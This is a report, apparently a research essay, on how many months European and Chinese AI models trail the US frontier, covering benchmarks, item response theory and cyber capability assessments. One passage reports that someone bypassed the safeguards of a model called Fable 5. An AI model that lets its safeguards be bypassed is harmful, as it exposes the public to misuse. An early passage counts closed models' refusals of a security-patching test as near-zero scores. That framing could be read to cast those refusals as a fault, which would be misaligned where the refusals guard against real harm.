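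When Mistral released the weights of Large 4 at the end of October, it called the model the best open-weight model for coding. Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one point more than GLM-5.3. Mistral left Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored 67%, out of its chart, presumably because Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights. Moonshot had promised to do so by 4 November (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*), so Mistral's lead among open-weight models on that test could last only a few days.

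Large 4's most impressive result is a score of 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and then patching real security flaws. Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that several leading closed models score near zero on this test because they refuse to do it. On a broader index of cybersecurity tests, Mistral's own chart shows DeepSeek and Xiaomi ahead of Large 4.

On 9 November, Maier called Mistral's Large 4 the strongest open-weight model from outside China, but Amazon's Ergo has almost certainly overtaken it since. Mistral may not need to have the strongest such model, because many of its customers want control more than the highest score. It is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

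### Other European developers

Few other European developers try to build large general-purpose models. Aleph Alpha, a German company that people once saw as Mistral's nearest rival, stopped competing to build them in 2024 and turned to helping companies and governments use AI. Black Forest Labs, also German, has made some of the world's best image generators, but these are not general-purpose models.

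The most ambitious public project is probably Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing center released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about an eightieth of the compute for Grok 4, which came out two months earlier. Apertus was probably well over a year behind the frontier when it appeared.

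Compute alone can't explain this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with only 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, yet the model, which came out two months after Apertus, scored 145 on the Epoch index, five points behind OpenAI's GPT-5. The Swiss team had other aims, including publishing all its training data and covering more than a thousand languages. But this European public project evidently had enough computing power to train a model much closer to the frontier.

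### Whether Google DeepMind counts as European

Europe's position looks very different if Google DeepMind counts as a European developer. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its Californian AI laboratory, but kept the headquarters in London.

Epoch AI is inconsistent about where frontier models come from. It writes that every model at the frontier since 2023 "has been developed in the United States", but its data lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Those models include Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score of any model in late 2025, at 154.

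Under the six-month rule, Europe has one frontier developer, London-based Google DeepMind, if developers are counted by headquarters, and none if they are counted by ownership. Counting by staff would give Europe a fraction of one, but nobody outside Google can say how large, because the Gemini teams are spread over several countries. Counting by headquarters or staff would add very little to the European Union's total, since Britain left in 2020, though Google DeepMind also has researchers in Paris, as well as in Zurich, which is outside the Union.

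Whether ownership or location is the right test depends on the question. Ownership matters to a government that fears losing access to AI, because an American parent company has to obey American law wherever its researchers live. Location is the better test of whether Europe can support frontier research. DeepMind is strong evidence that it can, though imperfect, since much of the work on Gemini happens in California. London's universities, courts and labor market were good enough for a leading laboratory once Google supplied the money and the computers.

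### Why Europe has so few

The common explanations for Europe's few frontier developers are too little capital, too little computing power, a fragmented market, heavy regulation, and researchers leaving. Comparing Europe with China is more revealing than the usual comparison with the United States. The investment and computing figures here come from Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025), and the developer counts use the six-month rule for December 2026.

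| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $109 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| Computing capacity (EU = 1) | 17 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Free to buy advanced chips | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frontier developers | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Lack of capital explains Europe's distance from the United States fairly well. It explains Europe's distance from China much less well, because China attracted less private investment than the EU and still has two frontier developers. (The investment figures may be assigned to the wrong year, because CFR gives the same $109 billion for 2024.) Capital may still explain the difference, since private investment leaves out what companies spend from their own revenue. Five of the nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, are large technology companies that can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. Europe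 has no internet company of that size, so Mistral has to raise its money from investors. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of over €21 billion, 商傳媒 reports. Most of that money came too late for Large 4, which Mistral must have started training by August.

The computing explanation has a similar weakness. China has about twice the EU's capacity, which seems too small a difference to account for the difference in results. Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. If they ran at a third of that speed, the total was

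4,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) × 1/3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is a rough estimate, but it is slightly more than Luong's figure for Alibaba's largest model of 2025 and four times Epoch's figure for Kimi K2 Thinking. Mistral had enough computing power to match the Chinese models of a year earlier, but it may have lacked chips for experiments. A company with a few thousand chips can train one large model but has few left to test ideas before committing to them.

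Some people blame Europe's shortage of frontier developers on its fragmented market, where a startup faces 27 national legal systems and two dozen official languages. Fragmentation may have made it harder for Europe to grow the kind of internet company that pays for AI research in America and China. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that Europe had produced 147 startups worth over $1 billion between 2008 and 2021, and that 40 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Fragmentation shouldn't matter much for selling a language model, which customers anywhere can use over the internet. Mistral has trained Large 4 in over 160 languages, including every official language of the EU, according to Franzen.

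Regulation gets more blame than it deserves for Europe's shortage of frontier developers. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which probably include Mistral's Large 4. But its rules for general-purpose models only took effect in August 2025, after Mistral had already fallen from 3rd to 25th, and they also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. China has strict rules too, including security reviews for public chatbots, yet it has many more developers. Investors may have seen the Act coming, and Europe's older privacy law may have already made data harder to use. Both effects are plausible, but neither seems large enough to explain why Europe has only one company on the list.

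The last explanation, that Europe's researchers leave, is only partly right. Switzerland has far more leading AI authors and inventors per person than the United States, so many evidently stay in Europe, but they often work there for American companies. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI opened an office in Zurich with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind's office there, and Meta hired all three the following summer. But American laboratories also train people who later start European ones, as Mistral's founders did.

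Europe's lack of large internet companies is probably the most important cause, because it fits both comparisons. Such companies can pay for years of research before it makes any money, and they can outbid startups for researchers. This judgment rests on three cases, and DeepSeek is a partial exception, since a hedge fund paid for it.

Europe shows that neither permission to buy chips nor a large population is enough to reach the frontier, so China wouldn't necessarily catch up if it could buy all the chips it wanted. But Europe isn't evidence that chips are unimportant, because a company that is allowed to buy 100,000 chips but can afford only 4,000 hasn't tested what it could do with the rest.

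### The plan for seven gigafactories

The EU's main response is to build more computing capacity. At a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centers, for about €30 billion (Xinhua, 2026). The pledge a year earlier was €20 billion. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* also reports her estimate that Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological independence. At the end of November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (EUbusiness, 2026).

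The 15% target is extremely ambitious. On the 2025 figures, the EU had about 5% of the combined capacity of the United States, China and the EU, and so less than 5% of the world's. To reach the target, the EU would have to at least triple its share while others keep building. If the world's capacity doubled every year from 2026 to 2030, it would grow sixteenfold, and the EU's would have to grow almost fiftyfold.

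€30 billion is unlikely to pay for that. Split across seven gigafactories, it comes to about €4.3 billion each, while Science|Business reported in 2025 that companies could already afford single systems costing $7 billion. If the trends of that time continued, the world's leading AI supercomputer would cost $200 billion by 2030, several times as much as all seven gigafactories together. The article also cited a warning that such projects can deepen a country's dependence on foreign suppliers, and most of the chips would surely come from Nvidia.

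Gwern's argument about scattered chips in China applies here too. Seven sites in different countries, each shared among many companies and universities, could be very useful to European industry without producing a frontier model. But the Commission originally planned about 100,000 advanced chips per site, 25 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. If Mistral could rent most of one site for three months, it could attempt a far larger training run than any European company has managed. It is unclear whether governments would let one company use most of a public computer for that long.

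## How many months behind Chinese models are

Counting the developers within six months of the best model requires measuring how far behind each one is, and those measurements vary widely. Different tests have put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, two, five and eight months behind the American leaders.

### Two kinds of lag and three ways to compute one

A backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. In the invented countries, Arden's best model scores 100 and gains two points a month, while Belmar's scores 96, so Belmar's backward-looking lag is two months. Its forward-looking lag is one month if it gains four points a month, and four months if it gains one. In the slower case, Arden will be at 108 by the time Belmar reaches 100.

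The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually mean the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on guesses about future chips, talent and unreleased models.

Even a backward-looking lag is awkward to compute, because models arrive in jumps and rarely have exactly the same score. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell between those of two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 had come out 49 days earlier and scored lower, and Claude Fable 5 had come out 37 days earlier and scored higher. There are three ways to turn this into a lag:

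- Use the nearest leading model above K3, which is Fable 5. This gives 1.2 months and is probably too short, because Fable 5 was better than K3.
- Use the nearest one below, which is Opus 4.8. This gives 1.6 months and is probably too long, because K3 was better than Opus 4.8.
- Fit a smooth line through each country's best models over time and measure how far apart in time the two lines are. This gives 2.9 months.

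The trend lines give a longer lag because K3 was unusually good for a Chinese model of its time. scaling01 prefers them because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is shrinking, but concedes that they hide sudden breaks in a trend and could be unfair to K3. The lines are a better guide to China's usual lag than to K3's own, which is better estimated from the two models on either side of it.

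### Item response theory

An index also has to combine many tests into one number, most simply with a weighted average. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, FrontierCode counts for 15% and a test of reading long documents for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Someone has to choose those weights, and the average measures something different whenever the tests change.

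Item response theory avoids some of these problems. Psychologists developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, from the scores alone. The expected score is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how sharply the test separates models of similar capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

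The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this formula. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score

1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72%.

On WeirdML, a test with the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, it should score 59%.

The formula also shows why harder tests can make a gap look wider. Suppose one model has a capability of 155.5 and another 160. On ARC-AGI they should score 89% and 96%, which looks close. On a test with the same slope and a difficulty of 158, they should score 37% and 60%. In a simple average these would count as very different gaps, but under item response theory both reflect the same 4.5-point difference in capability.

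Epoch estimates c, d and a by finding the values that together best reproduce all the scores, which requires at least four informative scores for each model. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

Points from different editions of the ECI may not be comparable. In October 2025, Epoch AI described seven points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In its December 2025 data, those two models are only about three points apart. Months are safer to compare because release dates don't change.

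The method has weaknesses too. It gives each model a single capability score, so a model that is very good at programming and poor at mathematics gets a middling score that describes neither. It also needs tests that the best models still find hard. The newsletter writer datamager, who refitted Artificial Analysis's data in a similar way, wants at least three such tests at any time but found only two.

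### An average of seven months since 2023

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, whose data run to December 2025. On its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

Part of that variation comes from the timing of releases. Until the follower releases something better, its lag grows by a day every day. The second half of 2025 is a good example:

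| Chinese model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 |

OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so China was 100 days behind when Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking in July and 229 days (over seven months) behind by 1 December. The 100-day gap is slightly below Epoch's four-month minimum, probably because Epoch keeps revising the scores. The gap more than doubled between July and December, though no Chinese model had become worse.

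The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0, or about two points either way. The best American score rose by about a point a month between April and November 2025, so two points corresponded to about two months of progress.

Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and that lag is shorter. Epoch put it at three months in October 2025 and, in May 2026, at an average of four months since January. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so these figures largely reflect how far Chinese models trail. But Meta made the best ones for much of 2023 and 2024, which is probably one reason the lag for open models is shorter than the seven-month average for China.

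### Eight months in the US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, estimated on 1 May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). That made it roughly level with GPT-5, released in August 2025. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
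|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Scientific reasoning | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
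| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI also uses item response theory, in a simpler version that gives every task the same slope. On its scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

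DeepSeek was an average of 35 points behind GPT-5.5 on three of the nine tests (hacking, PortBench and the puzzles) and four points behind on the other six. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of those six. DeepSeek's own published results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

### Objections to the eight months

CAISI hasn't published PortBench, and ARC-AGI-2's "semi-private" questions aren't public either, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair or whether DeepSeek's model failed because of a badly configured tool. CAISI is also part of the US government, and the US came out ahead.

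CAISI has good answers to most of this. A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, which is the main reason for keeping a test private. An independent foundation made ARC-AGI-2. CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure the model was running properly. The hacking test, on which DeepSeek fell furthest behind GPT-5.5, is public.

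Other researchers found the same pattern with different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. The lag is probably longer on private tests both because developers tune their models to public tests and because the private tests are newer and harder. DeepSeek's poor result on the public hacking test suggests that secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

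A better objection is that the estimated lag depends on the weights CAISI chose. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, have only one test each in the table. Applied to these nine tests, its rule gives half the weight to the three on which DeepSeek did badly. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks. Someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics could reasonably choose other weights and get a much shorter lag.

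The price comparison is harder to defend as a general claim about cost. CAISI wanted an American model of similar ability that didn't cost much more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The Chinese price advantage looks modest here because GPT-5.4 mini is one of OpenAI's small, cheap models, and CAISI had ruled out the expensive ones from the start.

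By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a former American flagship. On the tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

CAISI could best reply that a customer who wants this level of ability would buy the cheapest American model that has it, not last year's flagship. That is right for someone choosing a model today, but the British comparison is more useful for judging how cheaply a Chinese company can reproduce what the American leaders were selling five months earlier.

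### CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

The split between easy and hard tests was already there in December 2025, when CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 73.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known security flaws | 65.6% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 63.0% | 56.2% | 54.8% |
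| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 86.9% | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% |

K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems and came close in science, but it was far behind at hacking. On software, Claude Opus 4, then over six months old, scored 66.7%, higher than both.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. At hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had ranked the model's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% scored by the older Opus 4.6.

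The fall from eight months in May to six in July suggests more progress than the test scores show. GLM-5.2 was hardly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, with scores within about two points on seven of the eight tests given to both. The exception was the hacking test, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. GLM-5.2 also came out almost two months later, so if it had only matched V4 Pro, its lag should have been longer.

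In the meantime, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek did worst, and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a security flaw into a working attack. Much of the two-month improvement probably comes from these changes.

### Why Kimi K3 has two very different lags

Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch. On the ECI, scaling01 places it between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The trend lines also show a smaller gap on the Artificial Analysis index (2.9 months) than on the ECI (6.1 months).

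The ECI figure depends on scaling01's estimate of K3's score, because Epoch hadn't published one at the time. scaling01 fitted Epoch's first results for K3 together with some of Moonshot's and got 155.5, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. At the bottom of that range, K3 would have been level with Gemini 3 Pro, which was then eight months old. At the top, it would have matched GPT-5.5, which was about three months old. So the five-month lag could easily be wrong by two months or more.

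Some later evidence supports the estimate. On 1 September, Mozilla reported a gap of five ECI points between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. If Fable 5, with 160 points, was still the best closed model, the best open-weight model had about 155. That model was very likely K3, though Mozilla's chart shows only the gap and not K3's score.

K3's weakness in mathematics explains some of the difference between the indexes. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards the ECI, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Agent work and short programming tasks, which K3 was very good at, made up 58% of the weight in the July Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's own choice of tests had a similar emphasis, with 24 of its 35 published results covering vision and agent tasks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable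 5 on 12.

Before Epoch's results came in, scaling01 used K3's Artificial Analysis score to estimate its ECI score at about 158, nearly three points higher than K3 seems to have got. A score of 158 would have put K3 about three months behind, so its weaker results on Epoch's tests account for roughly half of the difference between the two lags. The rest must come from how the two indexes rank the American models.

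scaling01 thinks the ECI is the better measure of general ability and that the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness. That seems fair, although "general" here means whatever benchmarks researchers happen to have built, and they have built a lot of them for mathematics and science. A company that wants help with its spreadsheets may care very little about FrontierMath.

The two indexes gave conflicting rankings again in October. On the 23rd, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI. Two days later, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. That lead disappeared when the index switched to harder tests, which suggests that the older index had overrated Moonshot's models and that the longer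 lag was more accurate for difficult work.

### The lag in cybersecurity

Security agencies care about the lag in hacking ability because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. Once a Chinese company publishes the weights of a capable model, nobody can recall them.

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also says it probably underestimated the open models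 a little because it didn't tune its set-up for them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment, gives scores but no estimate of the lag in months.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, flaws turned into full control of the program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
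| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, released a month earlier. It finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable American models finished it in six or seven. Its overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone. K3's score of zero out of 41 for taking full control is the most telling result, because full control is what an attacker usually wants.

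Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done in April. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability.

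According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, on 16 October Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI. This lag may look longer than UK AISI's four to seven months only because the two organisations count from different dates. UK AISI counts back from the Chinese model's release, while Mantell and Stewart describe Epoch's figure as the distance between "today's" best open-weight model and the closed models it matches. If Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was about two months old, the model was only four or five months behind at release, and the cyber lag had hardly changed since July.

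### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026

The most recent estimate of the overall lag uses the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis's *开放权重模型比较* explains that the index applies item response theory to the firm's own tests. The index therefore combines a method like Epoch's with tests closer to those on which Moonshot does well.

On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days, or about three months, behind Claude Fable 5.1. Raschka uses the nearest-above method, which compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model that has at least the same score.

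The lag also depends heavily on which date is used. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and had grown to 93 by 3 December. Someone who only wants to use the model might prefer the 52-day figure, and someone who wants to run it on their own computers might prefer 64. Of the three figures, 93 days is the right one for how far behind China is today, unless a closed Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is better than K3.1 Pro.

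Raschka calculates a lag of 95 days for Kimi K3, counted from the release of its weights, which Moonshot had promised by 27 July. Counted from the launch, the lag would be about 84 days, or 2.8 months. This is between the lags on the other two indexes (1.2 to 1.6 months and 4.4 to 5.3 months), as one might expect, since the index Raschka used has something in common with each.

### Whether the lag is getting shorter

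| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 1.2 to 1.6 months (July 2026) | Narrowing until July |
| Progress Index, when weights came out | 130 days (January 2025) | 64 days (November 2026) | Narrowing |
| ECI, China and the United States | 7 months (average, 2023 to 2025) | 4.4 to 5.3 months (July 2026) | Slightly narrower, within the margin of error |
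| ECI, open and closed models | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (May 2026) | Stable or slightly wider |
| US government tests, all subjects | 8 months (May 2026) | 6 months (July 2026) | Unclear, because the tests changed |
| Hacking ability, British tests | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | Narrowing |
| Hacking ability, ECI method | – | 6 to 7 months (October 2026) | Only one estimate |

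According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus with a lag of 9.8 months. By June 2026, the same calculation gave 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. This trend can't be reliably extrapolated, because harder tests replaced the old ones in October and nobody knows how much the gap would have narrowed on the new tests.

The lag measured by the ECI has changed least. For open models, it rose by a month between October 2025 and May 2026, which is too little to mean much. The five-point gap Mozilla found in September was smaller than the eight points Epoch found in May, and would have equaled about two and a half months at the rate of progress then. But K3 was only weeks old at the time, and its American competitors released new flagships that month.

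Two narrower measures give similar or longer lags. Open-weight models were about seven months behind in September on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months using data from the organization METR on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. On Mozilla's figures, that length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models were catching up.

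Overall, the evidence suggests that the lag shortened between 2023 and mid-2026, mostly on practical work such as programming and office tasks, and much less, if at all, on hard reasoning. No estimate made since the summer is as long as the nine months that Ahmed reported as possible in late November, but there has been no new estimate from a broad set of private tests, where a lag that long would be most likely to appear.

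The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best American score on the ECI rose from about 160 in June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That is nearly three points a month, compared with about one a month in 2025. A country three months behind would have trailed by about three points in 2025 and would trail by about eight now.

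## Unreleased models and the limits of public comparison

Nearly all estimates of how many months China lags count from the day a developer released or announced a model. The developer's own staff had the model before that, sometimes for months, and some models never go on general sale. If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their models, public comparisons understate China's lag.

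Call the time between a model's first wide use by its developer's staff and its public release its holding time. Then

internal lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time.

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model four months after an American company releases an equally good one. If both companies held their models for two months before release, the internal lag is also four months. If the American company held its model for three months and the Chinese company for one, the internal lag is six months.

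### The three dates of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company had spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not release it generally, mainly because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. The company gave access only to selected organizations, for defensive security work.

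On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-level model for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fable 5 seems about as capable as Mythos Preview. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% range from 158 to 166, and Fable 5 at 160.

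Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on 23 October, scores above Fable 5 on the Progress Index, the scale Raschka used. If Fable 5 is a fair proxy for Mythos Preview on that index, the length of China's lag depends on which of the three dates it is measured from.

| Counting from | What happened | Lag until Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's staff got an early version | 7.9 months |
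| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | 6.5 months |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public | 4.5 months |

The first and last dates are 105 days apart, which is longer than the 93-day lag that Raschka calculated for K3.1 Pro in December.

The June date is right for customers, who could not use the ability earlier. The February date is better for judging which country could first use such a model in its own research. But the early version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later described, which is one reason scaling01 counts from April.

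The June date is also less clear than it looks. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 within days, after someone bypassed its safeguards and this led to a shutdown under export controls. Anthropic later restored it. Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters stopped it from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Only a small group of defenders could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some filters removed, so the June release did not make the model's hacking abilities broadly available.

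Mythos Preview hardly affects the lag of the earlier Kimi K3, because OpenAI had already released a better model than K3 by early March.

### The forecast of eleven months

In July, scaling01 also estimated when Chinese developers would reach Mythos Preview's level. Extending a trend line through the best Chinese ECI scores gave 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The 90% interval ran from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 (8.7 to 14.4 months). The central estimate of the lag would be 12.4 months if counted from February and 8.9 months if counted from Fable 5's release.

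Trend lines for single companies gave earlier dates, 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai. China can't reach a level later than its best company does, so the two kinds of line can't both be right. The national line may be too slow because it also runs through older models from companies that were improving less quickly. But choosing the two fastest companies after the fact overstates how quickly they are improving.

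The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats Mythos Preview's score as exactly 161, although the range for that score is 158 to 166. Moonshot's scores were rising by 13.8 points a year. At that rate, they would reach 158 in early October 2026 and 166 in early May 2027.

If Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview on 23 October, the forecast was badly wrong, because that date is two months before its national interval began and two weeks before its interval for Moonshot. But scaling01 was forecasting the ECI, and the Progress Index uses tests on which Moonshot does well. Extending Moonshot's ECI trend from K3's estimated 155.5 gives about 159 for October, just short of Fable 5. An ECI score for K3.1 Pro would settle the question. Without one, 11 months looks too long, but it is hard to say by how much.

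Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched in November, is less useful as a check, because Alibaba's claim that it beats Claude Fable 5.1 covers only coding.

China seems to have been faster in hacking, the skill that made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview. Rhodium Group expected China to have Mythos-level capability "within months". Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could already build complete attacks by itself in August. That was four months after Mythos Preview, far less than 11 months, though GLM-5.3 may not have been as good at it.

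### Models that outsiders see only through their results

Some unreleased models become known through what they produce. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December.

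These results are extraordinary, but it is hard to estimate a lag from them because a proof has no ECI score. Outsiders also can't tell how many other problems the models failed to solve, or whether a public model would have succeeded with the same amount of computation.

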